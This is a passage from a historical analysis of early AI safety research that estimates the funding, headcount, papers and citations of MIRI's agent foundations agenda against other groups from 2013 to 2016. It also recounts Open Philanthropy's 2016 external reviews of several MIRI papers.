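In August 2016, Open Philanthropy made a much larger commitment of $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI (*UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). Days later, MIRI (2016) announced that it had received a grant of $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. That grant was for both of MIRI's agendas, so we can't count all of it as funding for agent foundations.

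CHAI's grant was eleven times as large as MIRI's, but only about twice as large per year of funding, at about $1.1m compared with $0.5m. Open Philanthropy had also considered giving MIRI $1.5m a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers and given MIRI more per year than CHAI received. Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant, partly because it doubted the agenda's value.

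The half million still mattered to MIRI. It was the largest grant MIRI had ever received and its second-largest contribution of any kind.

### Who paid for MIRI?

Before Open Philanthropy's grant, individuals and their foundations paid for most of MIRI's work. In 2015, MIRI took in about $1.6m, of which $167,000 came from grants and the rest from fundraisers and other donations.

MIRI's largest early donor was probably Peter Thiel, whose foundation gave $1,627,000. MIRI lists the foundation among its past contributors, who gave less than $500 from 2015 onwards, so nearly all of this money arrived before 2015. Much of it must have paid for what MIRI did before it turned to mathematics. The total MIRI has received therefore exaggerates how much donors spent on agent foundations.

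Other large donors were Jaan Tallinn ($1.09m), Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar payment systems ($0.77m), the software developer Loren Merritt ($0.75m) and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans ($0.56m). These totals include gifts up to November 2021, so they don't show how much each donor had given by the end of 2016.

In 2016 MIRI raised $2,285,200 from 571 donors, 44% more than in 2015. Open Philanthropy gave 22% of it and Blake Borgeson, an individual donor, gave 13% in a single gift of $300,000, but MIRI still depended on a broad group of supporters. Its autumn fundraiser raised about $596,000 of its $750,000 target, and donors made up the difference by the end of December, according to MIRI's review of the year.

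In 2014, FHI got more than 80% of its budget from two large projects paid for by academic and industry funders. Beckstead noted that these funders placed fairly substantial constraints on most of its researchers. Daniel Dewey was an exception, because a donation from Alexander Tamas paid for his fellowship. By contrast, MIRI's supporters mostly gave to the organisation as a whole, so it could keep working on problems that no university department or research council had asked about.

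### Why commitments changed before spending

Funders announce a multi-year grant all at once, but the recipient spends it over several years. CHAI is the clearest example. Open Philanthropy had pledged it $5.56m by the end of August 2016, but CHAI had only just opened, and Farquhar put its spending for the year at $50,000, less than 1% of the pledge.

The same thing happened in strategy and ethics. The Leverhulme Trust committed £10m to a new Cambridge-led Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Farquhar estimated its 2016 AI safety spending at $50,000 as well. In July 2015, FLI promised £1m to the joint strategy centre of FHI and Cambridge. In *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the University of Oxford claimed that the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. By Farquhar's figures,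 MIRI spent considerably more than FHI in both 2015 and 2016.

A month later, Bostrom won €2m from the European Research Council. According to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), the project would draw on decision theory, but its aim was to find a better rule than the precautionary principle for handling catastrophic risks. That makes it macrostrategy, although it would turn up in a search for "decision theory".

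We can compare commitments directly with spending if we leave out companies, which didn't announce separate safety budgets. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1bn, but for AI research in general. FLI's grants for technical work at universities total about $3.1m over their full length, if we divide Farquhar's 2016 figure by his 37%.

| Technical work outside companies | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Money MIRI raised | $1.58m | $2.29m |
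| New multi-year grants to universities | $3.1m (FLI) | $5.56m (CHAI) |
| MIRI's share of new money | 34% | 29% |
| MIRI's share of spending | 100% | 60% |

MIRI lost its majority of the funding outside companies in 2015 when measured by money committed, but still had 60% in 2016 when measured by money spent. Commitments exaggerate the change because they compare one year of donations to MIRI with three or five years of funding for everyone else. If the grants are spread evenly over their terms, universities were getting about $2.1m a year by late 2016, up from almost nothing two years earlier. MIRI raised $2.29m, which by this measure was 52% of the yearly funding outside companies.

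## How many researchers worked on it?

MIRI employed seven researchers at the end of 2016, about half of everyone then working on a dedicated technical alignment team. Its share was larger in 2014 and 2015, although its team was smaller. If we include academics with safety grants, its share at the end of 2016 was under a third.

### The end of 2016

Farquhar estimated headcounts as well as spending in an analysis copied in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He lists seven research fellows at MIRI and three to four full-time equivalents (FTEs) at DeepMind. Most of those at DeepMind had just arrived, and the figure came from anecdotal information about hiring that DeepMind hadn't confirmed. He adds that OpenAI and Google Brain "probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs".

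The figure of 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs for OpenAI and Google Brain could be a joint total or a count for each company. If it is joint, MIRI employed 7 of 10.5 to 12.5 people, or 56% to 67%. If it is per company, MIRI employed 7 of 11 to 14, or 50% to 64%.

Farquhar's spending estimates fit the per-company reading better. His figure of $0.45m for OpenAI implies one and a half researchers there. Subtracting that and DeepMind's $1m from his total for companies leaves about $0.15m for Google Brain, or half a researcher. OpenAI and Google Brain would then have had two FTEs between them, and MIRI's share would be 7 of 12.5, or 56%.

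The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also had technical staff. It reported around 24 people in its review of the year, but that included associates and support staff. Armstrong and Evans were research fellows in technical safety, and Eric Drexler was studying how AI might safely automate its own development. There were also a few interns and outside collaborators. FHI probably had between two and four FTEs of technical staff, and three is a reasonable guess.

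The academics are harder to count. Farquhar estimates that FLI's 20 technical projects at universities spent about $1.16m in 2016. At FHI's full cost of about $129,000 for a year of a researcher's time, that would pay for nine FTEs, or nearly 13 if we count only salaries and basic expenses. If half the money went to existing research under a new label, the projects added only 4.5 of those nine FTEs.

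| Who counts | Total FTEs | MIRI's share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI and the three companies | 12.5 | 56% | 50–67% |
| The same, plus FHI's technical staff | 15.5 | 45% | 39–56% |
| The same, plus academics with FLI grants | 24.5 | 29% | 23–41% |

Benjamin Todd estimated that there were about 30 technical researchers in 2017, according to *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 forum post. His figure is a rough recollection from five years later, but it suggests that 24.5 is about right.

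Dividing Farquhar's $1.90m for strategy, ethics and outreach by the same $129,000 adds about 15 people, including FHI's technical staff. By this estimate, MIRI's researchers were 7 of about 36 people in the whole field, or 19%.

Not all seven MIRI researchers worked on agent foundations. If half of their time had gone to the machine learning agenda, as MIRI planned, 3.5 FTEs would have remained on the original one, no more than DeepMind's whole safety team. The shift was probably smaller, so the number was between 3.5 and 7, or 23% to 45% of the 15.5 people in dedicated teams. Armstrong worked on corrigibility and Evans on value learning, which count as agent foundations in the wide sense. Adding both to MIRI's full seven gives a generous figure of 9 out of 15.5, or 58%.

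### From one researcher to six

At the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time staff, but four of them ran the organisation and only Yudkowsky did research. FHI had two technical researchers, Armstrong and Dewey. All three researchers worked at least partly on agent foundations in the wide sense, since Armstrong had developed utility indifference and Dewey had proposed value learning. Agent foundations' share of technical researchers that year was therefore 33% if we count only MIRI's staff, and could be as high as 100% if we count everyone who worked on the subject.

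MIRI used its workshops to find recruits. Between June and December 2013 it received 227 serious applications and considered 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of them attended a workshop that year. Two participants from 2013, Fallenstein and Soares, became full-time researchers in April 2014. Fallenstein had already attended four workshops, and Soares had worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses before the December workshop (MIRI, 2014).

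LaVictoire joined in March 2015, bringing the team to four researchers, the number given in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). The team was back to three by July because Soares had become executive director. Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant joined between August and December, bringing it to six, according to Malo's *2015 in review* (2016).

The table leaves out university researchers, because nobody seems to have counted them before FLI's grants. The company figure for 2015 is Farquhar's spending estimate divided by $300,000. FHI's figures are guesses based on the technical researchers it is known to have employed.

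| End of year | MIRI | FHI | Companies | Total | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 33% |
| 2014 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 60% |
| 2015 | 6 | 2 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 58% |
| 2016 | 7 | 3 | 5.5 | 15.5 | 45% |

We can reasonably count all of MIRI's researchers in 2014 and 2015 as working on agent foundations in the wide sense, since Open Philanthropy described the agenda as the primary focus of MIRI's research up to its 2016 grant. Malo wrote that corrigibility was a mid-level priority in 2015 and value learning a low one, which is some evidence about the narrow sense. If the narrow topics took up the time of five of the six researchers, which is only a guess, the narrow share at the end of 2015 was about 49%.

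Later estimates of the field's growth are unreliable for these years. The model in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* assumes that every organisation grew linearly from zero in its founding year to its size in 2022. MIRI started in 2000 and has 15 researchers in the model's data, which implies about nine in 2013, when it had one. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists MIRI under "Agent foundations" with a founding date of 2000 and 10 FTEs. Read as history, that entry would suggest a sizable agent foundations team throughout the 2000s, when MIRI was mostly doing outreach.

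### Was MIRI almost alone in 2014?

In *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016), the blogger Peter McCluskey wrote that Yudkowsky had complained "somewhat plausibly" in mid-2014 that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

The complaint was wrong if taken literally. FHI was paying nine researchers that April, and Bostrom was about to publish *Superintelligence*. If two thirds of FHI's researchers worked on AI, in line with Farquhar's estimate of its budget, FHI had six AI researchers and MIRI had three, a third of the total at the two institutes.

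The complaint is much closer to the truth for technical research. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) estimated that fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment in July 2014. MIRI employed three of them, so its share was at least 75%. MIRI published this just before a fundraiser, when it had a reason to stress how few people were doing the work, and the estimate does seem slightly low. Adding both Armstrong and Dewey would make five people and lower MIRI's share to 60%, which is still a majority.

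By December 2016, McCluskey thought the situation had changed completely. At that year's Effective Altruism Global conference, he had found one of MIRI's talks hard to distinguish from a safety talk by someone with mainstream AI affiliations. He gave most of the credit to *Superintelligence*, which seemed academic and neutral enough for people to cite comfortably, and a smaller share to MIRI's own move toward mainstream machine learning. He also believed OpenAI was becoming more like MIRI, though he was very unsure by how much, and he credited Christiano with influencing both.

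McCluskey's account is one observer's impression, but the headcounts support it. Not counting the academics, the number of technical staff outside MIRI rose from about two at the end of 2014 to 8.5 two years later.

### Why people and money give different shares

Farquhar estimated that a researcher at OpenAI could cost about ten times as much as one at a lightly funded nonprofit, so MIRI might look much bigger if we count people instead of spending.

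Compared with the companies alone, MIRI had a similar share of spending and people in 2016, with 53% of the combined spending and 56% of the people. Its budget was about $263,000 per research fellow, close to the $300,000 that Farquhar assumed for companies. The figure was that high because the budget also paid for operations staff, workshops and outside researchers. The two shares aren't independent evidence, since Farquhar calculated company spending from headcounts.

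Including academics changes the comparison more, because they cost less per person. If we count those with FLI grants, MIRI had 39% of the money but only 33% of the people across MIRI, companies and universities. Academics also tended to work on safety part-time, so MIRI's share depends on whether we count names or hours. If each of FLI's 20 technical projects had involved three people, there would be 60 names for about nine full-time equivalents. MIRI's seven fellows would then be only 9% of all the names, including those at FHI and the companies.

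In 2014, MIRI had 100% of the technical funding in Farquhar's figures but about 60% of the technical staff, because he classified all of FHI's budget as strategy.

Both measures omit volunteers and occasional contributors, many of whom worked on agent foundations. In 2013 MIRI held four one-week workshops, with 8, 11, 11 and 13 participants, and a three-week workshop with 12, of whom five stayed throughout. If the other seven stayed for half of it on average, the five workshops took about 69 person-weeks, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Some of that was Yudkowsky's own time, but it is still a lot for an institute with one paid researcher.

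A decision theory workshop in March 2010 led to a mailing list. According to MIRI, much of the later progress on timeless and updateless decision theory was made on that list, mostly by people MIRI didn't employ. By early 2015, about 85 people had attended at least one workshop run by MIRIx, a network of local groups that studied MIRI's agenda. Most of them were probably learning the subject rather than adding to it, so counting them as researchers would greatly exaggerate the programme's size.

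The case for including MIRI's research associates is stronger. They were mostly unpaid until 2015, when MIRI began paying people at other institutions for significant amounts of research. Besides Armstrong and Garrabrant, who are already in the table, Malo named five: Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar and Kaj Sotala. If each of these five gave a quarter of their time, MIRI's share at the end of 2015 would rise from 58% to 63%.

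### People with more than one affiliation

Many researchers had ties to several organisations, so sorting them by employer makes them look more divided than they were. Dewey worked at FHI while he was a MIRI research associate. Armstrong also worked at FHI, and MIRI paid him for research.

Jan Leike is the hardest to classify. FHI hired him after his work with MIRI at the Australian National University, and he soon moved to DeepMind but remained an FHI associate. His FHI post was in its Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, according to FHI's news page *US IARPA Director Jason Matheny visits*. Farquhar counted that centre's budget as strategy, but Leike was a technical researcher, and he wasn't an exception. *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI* advertised another post at the centre that called for expertise in the technical aspects of AI safety.

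Paul Christiano was a MIRI research associate in 2013 and contributed to several of the main results in agent foundations. A count by employer would nevertheless put him under universities while he was at Berkeley and under companies after he moved to OpenAI.

It was also hard to separate researchers from funders. Muehlhauser, who led MIRI's turn to mathematics, had left by August 2015 to become a research analyst at GiveWell. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) mentions that Dario Amodei was advising GiveWell on AI at the time. Within a year, he had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

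### How much one hire matters

In a field of 15 people, small changes in staff have large effects on percentages. Suppose MIRI employs seven of the 15, or 47%.

| Change | MIRI's share |
|---|---|
| MIRI hires one more person | 8 of 16, or 50% |
| Another group hires one more person | 7 of 16, or 44% |
| One researcher moves to MIRI | 8 of 15, or 53% |
| One researcher leaves MIRI for another group | 6 of 15, or 40% |
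| Two researchers leave MIRI for other groups | 5 of 15, or 33% |

A single move can therefore create or remove a majority. If two of DeepMind's new researchers had started in January 2017 instead of at the end of 2016, MIRI would have ended 2016 with 7 of the 13.5 people in dedicated teams, or 52% instead of 45%.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 620 FTEs in technical AI safety by 2025, so one more hire would change an organisation's share by less than 0.2 percentage points. For 2016, though, one person's start date may be enough to explain a five-point difference between two estimates of MIRI's share.

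## What do counts of papers and citations show?

Agent foundations, narrowly defined, made up a little under a third of the technical alignment papers from 2016. Its share was probably much larger from 2013 to 2015, but there is less evidence for those years, and most of it comes from MIRI. Citation counts are of little use for either period because most of the citations came years later.

### Papers from 2016

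In December 2016 a donor posted a review on the Effective Altruism Forum comparing what the organisations working on AI risk had produced from roughly December 2015 to November 2016. The review, apparently the first comparison of its kind, discusses eight papers from MIRI.

| MIRI paper | Subject | Category |
|---|---|---|
| *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* | Cooperation by proof | Narrow |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Logical uncertainty | Narrow |
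| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Logical uncertainty | Narrow |
| *Logical Induction* | Logical uncertainty | Narrow |
| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | Agents that predict each other | Narrow |
| *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* | What human values are | Wide only |
| *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* | MIRI's second agenda | Machine learning |
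| *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* | Why most goals make an AI seek resources | Other |

Five of the eight papers (63%) are agent foundations in the narrow sense, and six (75%) in the wide sense. The paper on instrumental goals is borderline because it turns Omohundro's argument about AI drives into a simple mathematical model. Counting it as theory about idealised agents would raise the narrow share to 75%.

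But three of the five narrow papers are about the same problem, and MIRI thought *Logical Induction* had largely replaced the other two. If we count those three as one, the narrow share is three out of six.

None of the papers from FHI or Berkeley was agent foundations in the narrow sense. The review discusses five technical papers from FHI: two on interrupting an agent, two on inferring the preferences of biased people, and one by Jan Leike on exploration. CHAI had opened only that August, so its researchers had done the work in its three papers before then. Those papers are about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the off-switch game, and how a robot can act to learn more about a person's state of mind.

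Four more technical papers came from elsewhere: the Australian paper on self-modification, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how to contain an AGI, and one on a method for getting useful work from unreliable agents.

| Group | Narrow | Wide only | Other technical work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| FHI | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| CHAI's researchers | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
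| Others | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | 6 (30%) | 8 (40%) | 6 (30%) | 20 |

When the 20 papers are sorted by subject, agent foundations therefore makes up 30% of them in the narrow sense and 70% in the wide sense. Sorting by method instead would reduce the wide share to 35%, because all seven value learning and corrigibility papers from Oxford and Berkeley would move to "other technical work".

MIRI wrote eight of the 20 papers, or 40%, which is almost the same as its 39% share of technical spending that year. The match is partly luck, since adding or removing one paper would change the figure by a few points.

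Adding strategy papers lowers the shares. The review also covers Bostrom's paper on openness, two papers from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and an article on computer hardware from AI Impacts. With these four included, agent foundations made up 25% of the work on AI in the narrow sense and 58% in the wide sense.

### The reviewer's favourites

The reviewer also picked the five most valuable papers of the year. Three were agent foundations in the narrow sense: *Logical Induction*, the bounded version of Löb's theorem and the grain of truth paper. The other two were *Safely Interruptible Agents* and *Concrete Problems*, which the reviewer called "arguably the best paper of the year". Narrow agent foundations thus made up 60% of the top five, twice its share of all 20 papers.

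One reviewer's taste is weak evidence, and this reviewer had interned at MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute. The reviewer valued mathematical papers highly and also gave credit for work that nobody would have done without a concern about AI risk. Agent foundations does very well on the second criterion because, in the reviewer's opinion, few people outside MIRI would have produced MIRI's papers, even among those worried about advanced AI.

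If nobody else would have done MIRI's work, that is a good reason to fund MIRI, but it's also evidence against the idea that agent foundations dominated the field, because the approach depended on one small institute. The reviewer was also more confident that FHI's work would be useful than that MIRI's would, because AI might develop in a way that made MIRI's plans unworkable. The reviewer decided to give to both institutes, with somewhat more going to MIRI.

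The review leaves out forum posts and conferences, which probably puts MIRI at a disadvantage. It also leaves out much university research. The reviewer read more than 26 FLI-funded papers before running out of time, and discusses few of those by academics with no link to MIRI or FHI.

### What FLI's grantees published

The Future of Life Institute's 2016 annual report, *Making a Difference*, fills part of that gap. It reports 43 "published, peer-reviewed papers" from FLI's grants, although the list at the back has 42 entries. The table sorts those 42 entries by subject, based on their titles and FLI's summaries.

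| Subject | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations, narrow sense | 6 | Logical induction; self-improving systems |
| Agent foundations, wide sense only | 5 | Interruptibility; learning preferences |
| Other technical work on AGI | 2 | How to describe and compare tasks |
| AI strategy | 3 | Openness; how someone could build a malevolent AI |
| Ethics and law | 10 | Liability; driverless cars' moral dilemmas |
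| Verification and probabilistic inference | 5 | Proofs about systems that control machinery |
| Robust machine learning | 5 | Spotting unusual data |
| Robots and planning | 4 | Robots that describe what they have done |
| Privacy | 2 | Learning from confidential records |

Only the sixteen papers in the top four rows (38%) are clearly about advanced AI. Most of the rest deal with problems that existing systems already had. For example, one team built a language system that answers only when all interpretations consistent with its training data give the same output. This addresses a problem similar to identifying ambiguity, which is in MIRI's second agenda. It could be useful in a much more capable system, but it is also an ordinary way to avoid mistakes.

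Agent foundations in the narrow sense accounts for 14% of the 42 papers, and in the wide sense for 26%. Among the sixteen papers on advanced AI, the shares are 38% and 69%. The narrow figures include a paper by Bas Steunebrink and colleagues on systems that improve themselves. It addresses one of MIRI's research problems, but the Future of Life Institute describes its approach as more empirical, because the system tests its changes instead of relying only on proofs.

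Six of the 42 papers (14%) were listed under MIRI's grant from FLI, which was about 3.5% of the money awarded. That grant covered only about 5% of MIRI's spending in 2016, so other donors must have paid for most of the work on those six papers, and the figures don't necessarily show that MIRI was four times as productive as the other grantees.

The list also includes at least five entries that were preprints, working papers or technical reports at the time, rather than peer-reviewed papers. Four of those came from MIRI. Without these five, two of the remaining 37 papers (5%) are agent foundations in the narrow sense. Counting only peer-reviewed work would leave very little agent foundations work in the 2016 count and would exclude *Logical Induction*.

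We can get a better sample by combining the review with FLI's list. Nine papers appear in both, which leaves 40 different technical papers.

| Comparison class | Papers | Narrow sense | Wide sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical papers in the donor's review | 20 | 6 (30%) | 14 (70%) |
| Adding FLI's technical papers on advanced AI | 24 | 7 (29%) | 16 (67%) |
| Adding its papers on robust machine learning | 29 | 7 (24%) | 16 (55%) |
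| All technical papers from both sources | 40 | 7 (18%) | 16 (40%) |

The second row is probably the best estimate of the technical share for 2016, though it is incomplete. For example, the review's text doesn't discuss Everitt and Hutter's paper on wireheading or Leike's on Thompson sampling, but adding both would change the shares by only about two points. Agent foundations in the narrow sense falls well short of a majority in every row.

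### A larger database

The most thorough attempt to list the field's papers is Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (TAI stands for transformative artificial intelligence), released in December 2020. It has about 930 items. About 360 of these are papers, books and reports that safety-focused organisations produced between 2016 and 2020, and this is the only part that Riedel and Deibel tried to make complete.

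They included a paper if it was directly motivated by concern about the safety of transformative AI and had something substantial to add. They left out work that would probably have existed without that concern. This rule is close to the one behind the second row of the table above, and it excludes most research on verification or privacy.

Such a rule is hard to apply. In the comments, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected that judging motives can favour well-known organisations. He pointed to two papers from the same year with the same first author. Riedel and Deibel had included the one with co-authors at DeepMind but not the other, which had four times as many citations. Riedel replied that the bias was towards organisations focused on safety, not large ones, because those were the ones he and Deibel could ask for lists of papers.

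For 2016, this bias would favour MIRI, because the list of seventeen safety organisations includes MIRI but not Google Brain or the Australian National University.

The way Riedel and Deibel divide credit helps MIRI in some cases and hurts it in others. They split each paper equally between the safety organisations that employed its authors or funded it. The grain of truth paper shows how much the choice of rule matters. It had one author in Australia and two at MIRI:

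- If the authors share the credit equally, MIRI gets 67%.
- If only safety organisations share it, MIRI gets 100%, or 50% if FLI's funding counts.
- If all the credit goes to the first author, MIRI gets nothing.

Riedel and Deibel date a preprint by when it first appeared, but switch to the publication date once a journal or conference publishes it. Critch's paper on Löb's theorem would move from 2016 to 2019. They give a similar example from decision theory, a paper by Levinstein and Soares that had been available since at least 2017 but counts as work from 2020. Mathematical papers can spend years in review, so a count for 2016 that uses these dates would probably understate the amount of agent foundations work.

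We can't work out agent foundations' share of papers in 2016 from Riedel and Deibel's published analysis, because it adds up each organisation's papers over all five years and puts agent foundations in a single "technical safety" category with robustness and verification. They name CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI among the largest contributors to that category, but not MIRI. MIRI's absence is better evidence about the later years than the earlier ones, since MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research by 2020.

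The database is even less useful for 2013 to 2015. Riedel and Deibel warn that it covers those years incompletely, partly because organisations often lack full records. They also found many papers through earlier reviews and agendas, including one by MIRI, so a count of the older items would partly reflect what MIRI chose to cite.

### Papers from 2013 to 2015

MIRI's technical reports are the best starting point for these years. The version of its 2014 agenda that Springer later printed cites fourteen papers from 2013 to 2015 on the narrow topics by MIRI's researchers or collaborators. Half of them are about one problem, how an agent can trust its successors or its own reasoning.

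| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Successors and self-reference | 7 |
| Decision theory | 3 |
| Logical uncertainty | 3 |
| Realistic world-models | 1 |
| Corrigibility and value learning | 2 |

The last row contains the two companion papers that count as agent foundations only in the wide sense. Of these sixteen papers, 88% are agent foundations in the narrow sense. That share supports the view that MIRI concentrated on the narrow topics, but the list isn't a full record of its output. Soares and Fallenstein cited papers that supported their agenda, so they had little reason to mention MIRI's work on forecasting or strategy.

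To estimate a share of the field, we need to add work from later in 2015 and from other groups. *Reflective Oracles* and a paper on logical uncertainty by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, both from that year, are agent foundations in the narrow sense. Armstrong's paper on how an AI might choose its values and the two papers on preferences by Owain Evans and colleagues are not. That makes 21 papers, of which 16 (76%) fit the narrow sense. All 21 fit the wide sense if we sort them by subject.

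These figures are much less reliable than those for 2016, because nobody outside MIRI seems to have compiled a full list at the time. Eleven missing papers on other technical subjects would remove the narrow majority, and academics working on safe exploration or verification could easily have written that many. Even excluding their work, this is a majority of only about twenty papers in three years.

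### Citations

Citations could show which papers other researchers found useful. But a paper's citation total today mostly reflects how popular it became after 2016, because the field is much larger now.

In July 2026 a LessWrong user published a history of AI safety that includes a yearly count of preprints using the field's main terms. The count was 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. Of the preprints from those five years, 78% appeared in 2024 or 2025. If 10% of each year's preprints had cited a particular paper, it would have gained 35 citations in 2021 and 381 in 2025 without becoming more popular within the field.

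This growth helped some kinds of early paper more than others. The same history traces reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, back to *Concrete Problems*. Preprints on that technique and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it became a standard way to train commercial language models. Many of the researchers who wrote them have a reason to cite *Concrete Problems* and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which both deal with learning what people want, but much less reason to cite *Logical Induction* or MIRI's agenda.

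A large gap in citations today would therefore be good evidence that machine learning later became the dominant approach, but it wouldn't show that researchers in 2016 had paid little attention to agent foundations.

Counting only the citations made by the end of 2016 would avoid this problem, but the count would mostly reflect how long each paper had been out. By then, MIRI's agenda had been out for two years, *Concrete Problems* and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for about six months, and *Logical Induction* for less than four months. The Google Scholar totals that Riedel and Deibel collected also aren't broken down by citation date, so they can't be used for such a count.

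Riedel and Deibel themselves called the drawbacks of counting papers or citations "massive". They compared citations to discussion on Twitter, where the most discussed topics aren't the most important. They also found that papers on the edge of the field, such as those on driverless cars or interpretability, can dominate a ranking because they have a wider audience.

Citations to MIRI's papers are also hard to count because several of the papers had more than one title. These include the agenda and *Logical Induction*, which the Future of Life Institute lists as "Asymptotically Coherent, Well Calibrated, Self-trusting Logical Induction". A search for one title may miss citations to the other. Searching for the phrase "agent foundations" doesn't help either, because it hardly appears in preprints before 2024, according to the 2026 history.

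### Counting events

The compiler of that history also counted events, such as the founding of an institute, the publication of an important paper or a change of strategy. The dataset has 323 events from 2005 to June 2026. Excluding grants and other payments, 27 of them date from 2013 to 2016. Macrostrategy accounts for ten of those 27 (37%), more than any other category.

These event counts may not contradict the idea that agent foundations was the largest programme. The compiler warns that the number of events reflects how much the compiler recorded, not how much happened. Founding an institute and publishing a paper each count as one event. Several strategy institutes opened in these years, which raises the count for macrostrategy, while three years of mathematics at MIRI might add only two or three events.

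The dataset's "foundations and strategy" category combines agent foundations with macrostrategy, value learning and forecasting, so its figures support the popular account less than they seem to. The category makes up 67% of the events from 2005 to 2013 (six of nine) and only 6% of those from 2024 to 2026. The compiler names four strategy institutes that opened in the early period and two events at MIRI, which would account for all six. Agent foundations would then have two of the nine events.

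One of those two is doubtful. The dataset lists MIRI as founded "for agent foundations" in 2005, because the compiler thinks the institute began to focus on AI risk that year. But MIRI was already five years old, and the compiler elsewhere dates the start of agent foundations to 2013, when MIRI turned to mathematics. Other early details are also unreliable. The history describes Open Philanthropy as the field's first big donor, although Musk gave first, and gave far more in 2015. It also spreads CHAI's first grant over two years instead of five.

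## Did researchers outside MIRI take up the approach?

Researchers outside MIRI took up its description of the alignment problem, and many worked on value learning and corrigibility, but few joined its mathematical work on the narrow topics. The most direct evidence of its influence comes from 2016, when Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to judge MIRI's work while deciding how much to give it.

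### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and reviewed five of them. All five were agent foundations work in the narrow sense. One was about how a system can reason reliably about programs like itself, and four were about logical uncertainty, including logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

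Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four written results. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, by then an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed that result. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer.

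The five results weren't a fair sample of MIRI's best work. Open Philanthropy had asked for papers by newer staff to learn what further hires might achieve, and it avoided older work that Christiano might have co-written. This ruled out the papers on FairBot and reflective oracles. MIRI also suggested its paper on the grain of truth problem, which it expected to impress reviewers more, but Open Philanthropy didn't include it.

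The advisers may have been biased themselves. MIRI pointed out that all four had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so they were judging an alternative to their own agenda. But Christiano had also helped to produce several of MIRI's results, and Dewey had been a MIRI research associate. Better-informed reviewers with no stake in the answer would have been hard to find.

### What the reviewers thought

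A 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar impressed the reviewers most. It deals with the Löbian obstacle in HOL, a logic used to check proofs by computer. Fallenstein and Kumar showed that a version of a program which assumes that n + 1 sets of a certain enormous size exist can trust a proof that relies on only n of them. If a program must trust its successor's proofs before approving an update, one that starts by assuming three such sets can go through three rounds of updates, with each version assuming one fewer set than the version before it.

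In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an external reviewer called one paper's results an important milestone but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real program that updates itself. The reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start a project like the paper's immediately.

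Reviewers were much less impressed by *Inductive Coherence*, which describes a way to assign probabilities that respect the logical relationships between statements. One reviewer objected that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. If it took 2^(2^n) steps to produce its nth estimate, the fifth would take about 4 billion steps and the sixth about 18 billion billion. The reviewer also suspected that anyone who stopped the algorithm early would be unable to tell how close the estimate was to its final value. The reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area, but thought MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities".

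*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* received the worst reviews. It is about a forecaster that may have to wait longer and longer to find out whether its predictions were right. One reviewer found gaps in the proofs and thought it might be "self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the original problem was a lack of it. Another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

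Nate Soares made predictions about the external reviews in advance and published them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). The table compares his predictions with what happened.

| Paper | Predicted chance of a good review | Of a middling one | Of a bad one | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | Good |
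| *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Middling to bad |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Bad |

He was right that most reviewers wouldn't be impressed, but he gave the second-lowest chances to the paper that did best. He also said he would be surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

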